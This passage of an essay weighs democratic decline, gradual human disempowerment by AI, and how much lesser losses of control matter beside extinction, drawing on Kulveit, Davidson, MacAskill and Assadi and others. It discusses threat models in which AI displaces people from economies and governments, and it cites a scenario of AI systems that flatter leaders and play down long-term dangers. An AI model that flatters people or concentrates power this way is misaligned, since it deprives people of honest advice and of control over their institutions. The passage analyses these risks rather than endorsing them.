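The decline in democracy is especially relevant to how well institutions notice and correct problems. Of the 44 autocratising countries, governments censor the media in 32 and repress civil society in 30. In the United States, V-Dem's measure of how well the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, although elections remained stable. The figures are less informative about how well institutions decide and act. Some autocracies build railways quickly and some democracies cannot agree on a budget, so democracy can decline without a loss of institutional capacity.

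The size of the decline also depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, V-Dem's index of liberal democracy is 10% below its 2012 peak and back to its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it is 30% below its 2003 peak and back to its 1978 level. India makes a large difference because it has more than a sixth of the world's people and V-Dem has reclassified it from a democracy to an autocracy since 2005.

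Some political scientists doubt that democracy has declined so much. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic. However, these indicators could miss real changes, because a ruler who controls the press and harasses opponents can damage democracy long before it shows in election results.

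Even if V-Dem's figures are exactly right, the decline may not last. Nord and colleagues find that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed, though they warn that recoveries can be fragile. Ten of the 18 countries now becoming more democratic are reversing an earlier decline. The analysis website Re: Russia reports that Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, sees the current wave of decline as much slower than those of the twentieth century, and usually less violent and less consolidated.

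The current share of autocracies is weak evidence about the share in the distant future. Suppose that every year 1% of autocracies become democracies and 1% of democracies become autocracies. The world then moves towards an even split wherever it starts. V-Dem reports a rise of about 24 percentage points in the share of autocracies since 2005, but at these rates only about three points of that rise would remain after a century. The effect would last only if something changed the rates themselves, such as technology that made autocracies much harder to overthrow.

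Political decay is therefore likely to be temporary if the forces that reversed it before keep working. It is still dangerous while it lasts, because it makes a society worse at preventing and responding to disasters. Doctors who fear punishment may not report a new disease, and a leader nobody dares to contradict may misjudge the risk of war. The decay could become permanent if it left autocrats in power when it became possible to make a regime permanent.

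### What ties institutions to people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control that could happen while institutions grow more capable. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without people. If AI replaces people, the systems no longer need them, and deliberate steering becomes harder. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys its users.

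They discuss several ways in which institutions depend on people:

- Labour: wages make up about 60% of the United States' gross domestic product (GDP), and consumer spending about 70%. Firms need workers, and wages let workers influence what firms produce. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their main source of income and could no longer put pressure on employers by striking.
- Taxes: a government that lives off its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It would have less reason to do so if most of its revenue came from AI companies.
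- Consent: even ordinary government depends on most people obeying the law without being forced to. With automated administration and surveillance, a government would need less cooperation and could suppress unrest more easily.
- Soldiers and police: rulers have to avoid antagonising them and the communities they come from. As with coups, automated forces would remove that limit.

The best existing comparison for the loss of tax revenue is the rentier state, which earns most of its income from resources such as oil. Kulveit and his co-authors think such states can ignore their citizens more easily because they need less from them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which favours taxing AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose rulers provide many benefits but allow little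 political opposition. The comparison is therefore better evidence that citizens would lose influence than that they would become destitute. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so people may keep their influence if they secure it before governments stop depending on them.

### How the losses reinforce each other

Culture is the third system that concerns Kulveit and colleagues. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could create ideas and pass them on without human help, which would remove one limit on how harmful a spreading idea could be.

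A healthy government might keep companies in check, and a healthy culture might keep the government in check, but influence can also spread harm from one system to another. Companies that automate could use their profits to lobby against regulation and improve AI's reputation, as tobacco companies once did for cigarettes. A government worried about foreign rivals might accept the companies' arguments and automate its own work. As people came to rely on AI for news, advice and companionship, they might see less reason to object, and each of these changes would make the next easier.

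Attempts to repair one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody starves, but people now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Censoring harmful AI propaganda would give the government more control over what voters know. Giving voters more power instead would increase the influence over the state of whoever could manipulate public opinion.

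The early stages of this loss could feel like success. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes politicians who win elections with the help of AI advisers, and firms whose trading systems beat human traders, so competitors copy them. Later, a company's board might overrule its AI and see the share price collapse because the AI had a better strategy. Officials might want to change an automated service but no longer understand it well enough to do so.

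People could also become richer while losing influence. Kulveit and his co-authors call this relative disempowerment. Suppose the wealth that ordinary people control grows by 5% a year and the whole economy by 10%. After fifty years they are more than eleven times as rich, but their share of the economy is about a tenth of what it was. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford basic necessities.

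### Who would lose power?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that everyone would lose control in this way. In his post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), he argues that if AI does all the work, income will go to the humans who own the machines. They can use AI to invest their money, and governments can tax any wages that AI systems earn. He expects power to become highly concentrated, but among people. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, in a world where AI systems do what people want, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

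One reply is that people can own something without controlling it. Property rights depend on a government that enforces them, and people who live on investments have more to lose from confiscation than people who can go back to work. The British government still acts in the name of a monarch who has almost no say in what it does. But British monarchs lost their power in open conflict with Parliament, which executed one king and drove out another. Their history shows that rulers can keep formal authority after losing control, but not that they can lose control without anyone noticing.

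For most of humanity, it may not matter much whether power passes to AI systems or to the few hundred people who own them. People control the future jointly, and in both cases most of them would no longer have a part in doing so. The difference matters more for deciding how to prevent the loss. If power is likely to pass to the owners, limits on concentrated wealth and power may do more good than rules that keep humans in particular jobs.

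Voters might prevent either result. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper proposing a corporate form for AI agents called the A-corp, argues that people will keep the power to vote and regulate, and can tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This is persuasive for the early stages, when governments still need workers and taxpayers, but less so later, because a government that no longer needed its citizens could hold elections without letting them change much. *Token Taxes* therefore recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after people.

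### Warning, regulation and resistance

Davidson also thinks leaders would foresee the danger. If AI systems are truthful, they can warn presidents and company directors that current policies will leave them powerless. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders might be able to agree on limits, and governments can regulate competition between firms. Similar truthful AI assistants could help ordinary citizens understand legislation and defend their interests.

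Truthful advice helps only if people want it and can act on it. A leader might accept a policy that brings wealth and power for life, even if it leaves their successors with nothing. Rivals might agree that they should all slow down but disagree about who should give up the most. A government's AI might serve the institution rather than its current leader. An AI that served the leader personally would warn the leader effectively but might also help create a dictatorship. Davidson himself describes a scenario in which people choose AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, while the minority who want honest advice fall behind.

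Regulation would also have to withstand competition between countries. Kulveit and colleagues recommend limits on AI's autonomy and on its ownership of property, taxes on its revenue, and systems that humans can understand. But the more profit a rule prevents, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that refuse to automate may lose power to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as temporary measures.

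Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their account leaves out much of politics. It includes only feedback loops that make the problem worse, but workers may strike, voters may turn against AI, and new parties may demand restrictions. Anticipation alone could provoke such conflict well before AI can replace most people. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

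History supports Jedlička's view that resistance is likely, but resistance does not always succeed. Strikes and mutinies work because employers need workers and rulers need soldiers. If automation removes those needs, people have the most leverage at the beginning, when the danger is least obvious. Davidson thinks a gradual problem can wait because people will understand it better once it begins. The wisdom of waiting depends on whether alarm becomes widespread before people lose the means to act on it.

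The layered-defence model is harder to apply here, because it does not cover whether the institutions operating each layer still answer to people. An AI-run government might be so good at preventing pandemics and nuclear war that the risk of extinction fell even as people lost control. The loss would be temporary if people could still take back control by voting, striking or changing the law. If they lived well but could never direct their civilisation again, it would be permanent, though still partial as long as most of the future's value remained. Kulveit and colleagues would call even this comfortable version an existential catastrophe, because people could no longer use the economy's resources for their own ends. If AI-run businesses then outbid people for food, land and energy, resilience would fail too, and the loss of influence could end in extinction.

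## How much weight a lesser loss deserves beside extinction

Work to protect human control competes with work on extinction risk for money and attention, and a government must sometimes trade one off against the other. To do that, it needs to measure both on the same scale. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi provide such a scale in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which argues against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

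### Two ways to improve the future

They compare each action with a baseline in which someone wastes the time or money available. Let P be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. The letter x stands for the action and b for the baseline. If a future after an existential catastrophe is worth nothing, the action raises expected value by

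ΔEV = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The term (P_x − P_b)K_b is the action's existential impact, the part of its value that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The term P_x(K_x − K_b) is its trajectory impact, the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that if it does, the future is worth 0.5 on average, where 1 is the best future possible. Raising the chance to 82% adds 0.01 to the expected value of the future, while raising the average from 0.50 to 0.52 adds 0.016. The lower that average is, the less an increase in the chance of avoiding catastrophe is worth compared with an equal increase in the average.

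The division between the two kinds of impact is partly a convention. If an action raises P from 0.4 to 0.8 and K from 0.5 to 1, the formula gives an existential impact of 0.2 and a trajectory impact of 0.4. Counting the improvement in K first would swap those figures, but the total is 0.6 either way. For small changes, the order makes almost no difference.

As MacAskill has pointed out in a forum discussion, P also differs from the probability that people survive, because some existential catastrophes leave people alive.

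### A world government that prevents extinction

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a time when small terrorist groups can make biological weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from these weapons this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If we ignore other risks and set K_b at 1, the result is

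ΔEV = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice because only the gain of 0.01 counts. Under expected value, it is the worse choice unless it would remove an extinction risk of more than 5%.

This result does not depend on longtermism. For someone with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of immediate death means losing 0.4 years on average. Making all forty years 5% worse is equivalent to losing two years. Many people would still choose the worse years over the 1% risk, since they fear death more than they would if only the lost years mattered to them.

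The result depends much more on how long the danger and the government last. If terrorists posed the same 1% risk every century, the total risk would pass 5% in the sixth, and the government would be the better choice. If the danger lasted one century and the government reliably dissolved when it ended, a million-year future would lose only 0.0005% of its value, compared with the 1% the government saved. The case is therefore an argument against accepting permanent authoritarian rule to escape a small, temporary risk, not against strong international authority in general.

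### How the dispute began

The philosopher Nick Beckstead raised the underlying objection in 2013. He distinguished actions that bring ordinary short-term benefits, actions that speed up development, and actions that change its course, which he called trajectory changes. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so Edison mainly sped up development. The US constitution was written by a particular group of men, could easily have been different, and is hard to amend, so adopting it was a trajectory change.

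Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change, but Beckstead saw no proof that it was always the most effective one to attempt. He thought Bostrom's argument showed that the long-term future matters enormously, but not that reducing existential risk is the best way to influence it. Beckstead agreed that preventing extinction would do more good than making the future a millionth better. Still, the larger problem may not be the better one to work on if it is harder to solve or already has more people working on it.

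Bostrom replied that weakening a principle can always make it more likely to be true, but that a principle requiring only that people do what is best helps nobody choose. He added that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes. In a passage that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, he said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall into "very good ones and very bad ones", and less useful if their value varies continuously. He accepted that some things, such as global values and coordination, might vary continuously. So by 2013 both men knew that their disagreement depended on how the value of likely futures is distributed.

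### Why maxipok needs Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi use the name "Dichotomy" for Bostrom's assumption that possible futures cluster near either very low or very high value, with little in between, and that nothing we do can change this. If the assumption is right, we can help much only by making the good cluster more likely.

They also turn maxipok from advice into a claim that can be true or false. Their version is that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

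Dichotomy has to be almost exactly true, with very tight clusters, to support maxipok in this form. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the most effective action against existential risk gains 0.10 without making surviving futures worse, and that no action can gain more than 0.002 by making them better. Any action within 90% of the best is then worth at least 0.09, so at least 0.088 of its value comes from reducing risk, which is 88% of the maximum. Trajectory impact can therefore be at most a fiftieth of the existential impact that people can achieve. Few governments could reduce existential risk by close to ten percentage points. If the most they can manage is one point, the claim fails if some reform could make surviving futures 0.03% better.

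### Would good societies converge?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity pulling in any object that comes close enough. On this view, a civilisation that achieved even 1% of the possible value would probably go on to achieve 90%. The harm done by the world government would fade as later generations improved on it.

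Their counterexample is an immortal dictator with secure power. He might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. Even if knowing what is good is enough to motivate someone, he could avoid hearing moral arguments in order to keep his present aims. Competition would not correct him either, because he would have no competitors.

One argument for convergence requires only a weak desire to do good. As people become richer, each extra unit they spend on themselves benefits them less, but each extra unit they spend on a moral cause may do as much good as the last. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. Suppose someone's utility is U = ln x + y/1,000, where x is spending on himself and y is spending on moral goods. He spends the first 1,000 units on himself and everything after that on doing good, so with a million units he gives away 99.9%. A very rich civilisation might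 then devote almost everything to morality, even if its members cared about it only slightly.

But selfish desires for more resources do not always weaken as people get richer. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People might also pursue mistaken moral aims, such as filling the galaxy with temples to a god who does not exist.

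One reader of the essay answered that people who want to do whatever is right, without commitment to a particular cause, should come to agree as they share evidence and arguments. Someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows would not, because no fact would settle their difference. This is a good reason to expect some convergence among open-minded people, but not to expect that they will hold power.

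### Could value have a ceiling?

Dichotomy could also be true if there is a limit to how good the world can be and most surviving civilisations come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily, with little suffering and a restored natural world. Few people would give it up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Refusing that gamble implies only that the better future is less than 1,000 times as good as the utopia, so the utopia could still be far below the limit. To show that the utopia has at least half the value of the best future, people would have to refuse even odds of the best future and extinction.

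A view of this kind adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that levels off, such as tanh. If a civilisation's total wellbeing is 2 on some scale, its value is tanh(2), or about 0.96, and no increase in wellbeing could raise it above 1. The ceiling has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that humanity hasn't already done so, because then there would be little left to gain from surviving.

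These views also make the value of what we do depend on distant events. If wellbeing elsewhere in the universe counts, alien civilisations may already have produced most of the value the ceiling allows. Suppose their wellbeing totals 2 and humanity can add 0.01 or 0.02. The larger addition is worth 1.98 times as much as the smaller. The curve is almost straight over such small changes, so someone who accepts a ceiling should act much like someone who does not, and should care about modest improvements.

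Suffering raises a harder problem. MacAskill and Assadi find it very implausible that there is a limit to how bad things can get. They imagine a future in which vast numbers of beings live in agony, and a new technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before that future begins or make the future ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, using the technology is worthwhile only when the painless end is more than 90% likely. (Their printed condition swaps the two probabilities.) If value has an upper limit but no lower one, futures can range from good to almost unimaginably bad, and reducing suffering in a bad one can matter a great deal.

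They add that humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If a happy Earth already has close to the greatest possible value, a chance of more than about one in 10²² that someone fills all those systems with suffering makes humanity's survival bad in expectation. Maxipok would then be wrong to recommend preventing extinction.

A defender can reply that this argument goes too far, because many people adopt a ceiling to keep tiny probabilities of enormous value from governing every decision, and they have the same reason to adopt a floor. With limits at both ends, the one-in-10²² possibility would no longer dominate the decision. The problem of distant civilisations would remain, and it would still be hard to set the ceiling at exactly the right height.

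### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The last defence supposes that some use of matter and energy, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", is vastly better than almost any other. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per joule. On this view, the future of a civilisation that doesn't make valorium is worth almost nothing compared with the future of one that does. In the version MacAskill and Assadi test, ordinary good uses of resources are on average less than a thousandth as valuable as the best.

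An estimate of how much a lesser loss matters has to rest on what future people are likely to do. The fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't help, because nearly all of them also fail to be working cars, yet General Motors produces cars reliably.

Reports of extreme experiences provide some support. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Taken literally, and assuming the bliss lasted five seconds, this would make it more than 60 million times as good as ordinary time, which is hard to believe. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Reaching a factor of a thousand would take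 ten such doublings.

Other evidence points the opposite way. How bright a light looks, or how heavy an object feels, rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may behave similarly. MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and ten years that are neutral except for three days of the best possible experience. Anyone who prefers the first option is implying that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as those moments. But people may be unable to imagine such experiences, and human minds did not evolve to be as happy as possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this defence, which seems right.

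### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of the universe, and only some of them might produce it. Suppose a galaxy is worth 1 if it has good owners, who use it in the best way, and 0.001 otherwise. The value of the future then rises continuously with the good owners' share, from about 0.30 if they hold 30% of the galaxies to about 0.31 if they hold 31%. Since survival is worth only 0.30 on average, raising their share by one percentage point is worth more than three times as much as lowering extinction risk by one percentage point.

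One reader objected that dividing the universe among many groups might support Dichotomy instead. If 10,000 groups each independently have a 30% chance of using their territory well, the share used well will almost certainly be between 28% and 32%, so surviving futures would all be about equally good. But this supports maxipok only if nobody can change the 30%. The groups would probably descend from a few societies on Earth, so an early change in those societies could affect them all. MacAskill and Assadi's argument is strongest if a few powers divide space soon after AGI, and weaker if settlers keep changing their values and trading territory long afterward.

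They also argue that if we aren't sure whether Dichotomy is true, we have to average over the possibilities, and the resulting distribution will usually include many futures of middling value. In the world-government case, suppose that the government does no lasting harm if Dichotomy is true and lowers the future's value by 5% if it is false. Forming it is then worth 0.01 minus 0.05 times the probability that Dichotomy is false. Someone more than 80% confident in Dichotomy should still form the government.

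That threshold assumes the stakes are the same whether or not Dichotomy is true. If surviving futures are ten times as valuable when Dichotomy is true, forming the government is the better choice for anyone who gives Dichotomy more than about a 29% chance. Philosophers have no agreed way of comparing stakes between moral theories. One method treats the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes as equal across theories, so the theory with valorium has no higher stakes than its rivals. Another treats some familiar harm, such as a stubbed toe, as equally bad across theories, which gives the theory with valorium much higher stakes.

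MacAskill and Assadi distrust the second method because it has no natural stopping point. A theory on which the best uses are 100,000 times better than the rest would outweigh one on which they are 1,000 times better, unless it were at least a hundred times less likely. A still more extreme theory would then outweigh both. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends Dichotomy by appealing to high stakes. The case against Dichotomy remains persuasive, but it depends on a choice of method that nobody has fully justified.

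### In defence of a rule of thumb

The opening section's suggestion that most lock-ins would be existential catastrophes came from Cotton-Barratt, Ord's co-author on the expected-value definition of existential catastrophe. He objected that maxipok is a heuristic, as Bostrom had made clear, so it cannot be true or false, and people should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. He argued that MacAskill and Assadi had replaced it with a much stronger claim, which committed its defenders to an implausibly strict form of Dichotomy.

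His suggestion about lock-ins is a weaker form of Dichotomy. Suppose four in five possible harmful lock-ins would destroy 95% of the future's value and the rest would destroy half. Existential cases would then account for 88% of the expected loss, and Maxipok would miss fairly little of it. If only one in five were that severe, Maxipok would miss about two thirds. Nobody has a reliable list of possible lock-ins, so any claim about what most of them would do rests on judgement.

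Even if Cotton-Barratt is right, governments still have reason to prevent dictatorships and premature settlements of power, though they would classify that work as reducing existential risk. His weaker claim matters in practice mainly when the two goals conflict, as in the world-government case. Decisions of that size are rare and important enough that governments should estimate both effects instead of relying on a rule of thumb.

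Cotton-Barratt also said that before discarding maxipok, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, not just an argument that they exist. Yet he had himself argued against treating maxipok as a guide for nearly everyone, because other heuristics might work better. *Against Maxipok* suggests several goals, including distributed power over AI and better treatment of digital minds, but does not estimate what any of them would achieve. A reader of that summary pointed out that maxipok has a similar weakness. People who agree on reducing the risk from AI still disagree about whether to stop developing it or try to succeed before someone less careful does.

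A simple rule is also easier to agree on. China, Russia and the United States could all promise not to do things that might end the world. They would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures should shape the long-term future, and trying to settle that question might start the power struggle it was meant to prevent.

### Strong arguments and uncertain numbers

Greaves and Tarsney (2023) give a further reason for caution in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They say the usual argument for longtermism supports only the minimal version, which holds that philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should direct much more effort to existential risks from technology. This might require no more than 2% of world income. The expansive version holds that there are many other ways to improve the far future, that the far future should dominate nearly all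 decisions, and that this would remain true even if more than half of the world's income went to such work.

They are very uncertain about attempts to improve values or institutions permanently. Talented people have been trying to do this for thousands of years, often in opposite directions, so one more person may make little difference. Extinction is obviously permanent, but they see no equally clear mechanism that would preserve a reform. They also think estimates of a reform's long-term value depend on "squishy" subjective probabilities. They suggest people might start by assuming that any one choice has only a tiny effect on the distant future.

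If we accept that starting point, a large but uncertain estimate can count for very little. Suppose that effects on the future's value typically lie within about 0.01% of zero, and we estimate that a reform will improve it by 1%, give or take 1%. If we combine the two using the standard formula for normal distributions, the expected improvement is about 0.0001%. With an estimate of 0.1%, give or take 0.01%, the expected improvement is 0.05%, which is 500 times as much even though the estimate is ten times smaller.

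But many estimates of extinction risk, including Ord's one in six, are speculative too, as is any estimate of how much a research programme would reduce that risk. Greaves and Tarsney acknowledge that a decision not to work on institutions would also rest on subjective probabilities. MacAskill and Assadi would dispute the claim about permanence, since they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. The caution therefore applies most strongly to broad cultural reforms, and less to preventing a specific takeover that AI could make permanent.

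Protecting institutions can also reduce extinction risk directly. Greaves and Tarsney mention better education, forecasting and government decision-making, as well as efforts to prevent war between great powers. Someone who doubts that any reform will last a thousand years can still support these measures for their effects over the next fifty years.

In 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week called Existential Choices on whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving the futures in which humanity survives. Some participants thought extinction prevention would attract wider support. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance that everyone in the country dies would be worth more than $3 trillion to Americans. One contributor concluded that society would eventually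 spend heavily on reducing such risks but keep neglecting questions such as who should own other star systems, so extra work on those questions might achieve more.

Others doubted that the $10 million figure could support this argument, because agencies use it to compare small safety measures, and governments spend far less than it implies on many cheap ways of saving lives. The argument from neglect also needs evidence that extra work would succeed, since few people may be working on a question because nobody knows how to make progress on it. Another contributor described trajectory changes, with deliberate exaggeration, as long-term power grabs by people with particular values. That criticism is fair when people want to spread a doctrine, but it applies much less when they defend elections that their opponents might win.

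### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to focus on a broader class of "grand challenges" rather than exclusively on existential risk. These are events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space, and the institutions in place during the transition to AGI.

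A certain and permanent loss of 5% of the future's value is fifty times the 0.1% threshold, and a 2% chance of the same loss just meets it. The thirty-year tyranny destroys 0.003% of a million-year future, so it qualifies only if it also raises the risk of existential catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points. Ord estimates the total natural existential risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, which is a tenth of the threshold.

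The 0.1% threshold measures how much is at stake, not how much anyone can do about it or at what cost. A government might be able to remove a small danger cheaply but not know how to reduce a large one. The threshold is therefore more useful for deciding what deserves investigation than for dividing a budget.

### Losses that may grow

A lesser loss of control can also lead to an existential catastrophe. Let the cost of an existential catastrophe be 1, and let q be the chance that a lesser event causes one that would not otherwise have happened. If it does not, the event reduces the value of the affected part of the future by a share s, and that part makes up a share d of the whole. The expected cost of the event is

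q + (1 − q)sd.

The table applies this to a loss that lowers value by 5% while it lasts.

| Event | q | d | Expected cost | Part due to escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, cannot escalate | 0 | 1% | 0.0005 | None |
| Temporary, may escalate | 5% | 1% | 0.050 | 99% |
| Permanent, cannot escalate | 0 | 100% | 0.050 | None |
| Permanent, may escalate | 5% | 100% | 0.098 | 51% |

The expected harm from a temporary loss depends almost entirely on q, the chance that it escalates. Even a 1 in 2,000 chance of escalation adds as much expected harm as the loss itself, which lasts 10,000 years in a million-year future. A policy that considered only existential risk would therefore treat most temporary losses correctly, provided it counted their indirect effects on that risk.

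For a permanent loss, counting only existential risk would miss about half of the harm in the last row of the table, and all of it if the loss cannot escalate. The dispute over Dichotomy matters most here. Maxipok does well if later generations would reliably repair a 5% loss, because d is then small, but it can recommend the wrong policy if they would not.

Some temporary losses might become permanent without becoming existential, if a regime uses each period in power to secure a longer one. We can include this possibility by using the expected value of d. If a loss that would normally affect 1% of the future has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, d rises to about 11%, and the direct harm from a 5% loss rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0055, even if q is zero.

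The value of q can also be negative. An emergency government might temporarily take control away from people but contain a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. For the temporary loss in the table, reducing existential risk by just 0.05 percentage points would offset the direct harm. Whether to resist such a government depends on whether it will give up power and what it might do before then.

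To compare policies, one multiplies the size of each loss by how much a policy reduces its probability. Suppose one programme would lower the chance of the permanent loss in the last row from 2% to 1%, and another, at the same cost, would lower extinction risk by 0.05 percentage points. The first gains almost 0.001 and the second 0.0005, so protecting control does about twice as much good. If the loss were temporary and could not escalate, the same one-point reduction would gain only 0.000005, a hundredth of what the extinction programme achieves.

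## The value of keeping choices open

The comparisons so far treated the value of each possible future as known, but people may be badly wrong about it, and some choices cannot be reversed once they discover the mistake. Bostrom therefore wants to preserve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He argues that this ability has great option value, which is the expected value gained by delaying an irreversible choice until people know more, and that preserving it requires preventing any existential catastrophe.

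He does not estimate this option value, and without an estimate nobody can tell whether it is large enough to justify waiting. Economists worked out how to estimate option value for decisions about land in the 1970s.

### When waiting is worth its cost

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. If people may later learn more about what the area is worth, the case for developing it now is weaker than the expected benefits suggest. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the argument depends on uncertain benefits, an irreversible decision and a chance to learn. Delay can then be the best choice even if it means giving up some benefits, including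 for people who are indifferent to risk.

The same reasoning applies to a permanent world constitution based on today's values. Suppose there is a 60% chance that those values are right, and that adopting the constitution now yields 100 if they are right and 20 if they are wrong. The expected value of adopting it now is then 68. Waiting reduces the payoff by 10 but lets people find out which values are right and choose accordingly, so it yields 90. If they learned nothing in the meantime, waiting would yield only 58. Economists call this difference of 32 quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

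An irreversible choice therefore has to be worth more than usual to be justified. If the only alternative were a world worth 60 for ever, the constitution's value of 68 would be enough to justify adopting it. If people can instead wait and learn, the constitution has to be worth more than 90, so they should adopt it now only if they are more than 87.5% sure of their present values.

Making a choice reversible can be better than postponing it. Suppose a later generation could amend the constitution with a loss of 5, and mistaken values did little harm before then. Adopting it now would be worth 98, which is better than waiting.

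People also have to be able to learn while they wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But people can learn some things about a political system only by living under it. A ten-year trial in one country may teach them more than a century of debate, provided the country can reverse it.

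### Whether later people would use the choice

The figure of 90 assumes that later people will certainly learn which values are right and act on what they learn. Suppose they do so only with probability q, and otherwise adopt today's values after the delay. Waiting then yields

90q + 58(1 − q) = 58 + 32q,

which is more than 68 only if q exceeds about 31%.

The main objection to Bostrom's argument is that q may be lowest in the futures where people most need to change course. Rozendal (2019) makes it in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, a philosophy thesis, and in an excerpt called *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. To correct a bad future, people need both the ability and the motivation. A secure dictator may be able to change course but not want to, while the citizens of a divided world may be unable to coordinate on a change they want.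 If people had both the ability and the motivation, their future would probably be going well already. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* applies this to the worst cases, arguing that a dystopia would probably not persist if its inhabitants could reflect carefully and act together.

The objection affects the worked example more than the average value of q suggests. If today's values are right, people who never reflect on them will adopt them anyway, and the only loss will be from the delay. So the only q that matters is the one for worlds where today's values are wrong. Suppose people have a 90% chance of reflecting well and acting on the result if their values are right, but only a 20% chance if their values are wrong. The average q is 62%, twice the threshold, but waiting yields only 64.4, so they should commit now.

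Rozendal criticizes appeals to the option value of preventing extinction, including the idea that our descendants could choose to die out if the future looked bad. The objection is much weaker against policies that protect people's ability to correct mistakes, because those policies raise q. Raising q from 40% to 50% adds 3.2 to the value of waiting, but raising it from 10% to 20% makes no difference to someone who can commit now, because committing is still better. Protecting the means of correction is therefore worth most where people already have a fair chance of using them.

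Many futures also lie between dystopia and one that needs no correction. Governments that allowed lead in petrol did not set out to harm children, and almost all of them banned it as the evidence grew. Option value comes largely from futures like this, in which well-meaning people make serious mistakes but can correct them. The order that makes every century 5% worse is harder to classify, because its people might be willing and able to reform it yet never notice the loss.

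### Bad options stay open too

Humanity's survival keeps terrible futures possible as well as good ones, a point Rozendal makes about descendants who have great power but lack wisdom or cannot coordinate. Suppose people who wait will choose correctly unless a faction uses the delay to bring about a future worth −100, much worse than extinction. Waiting is then better than committing only if the chance of this happening is below about 12%.

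This does not necessarily favour committing to today's values. People could close off the worst options and leave the rest open, as in the earlier example of a constitution that bans a vote to end all voting. They would need to be confident that those few options are bad, but they would not need to know which future is best. However, someone has to enforce the ban, and the enforcer may be the faction they should fear.

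### When learning favours using things up

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked whether the prospect of better information always favours flexibility. It does when the choice is all or nothing, and also in his example of a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not the reverse. The more the planner expects to learn before making a second decision, the less land the planner should pave at first.

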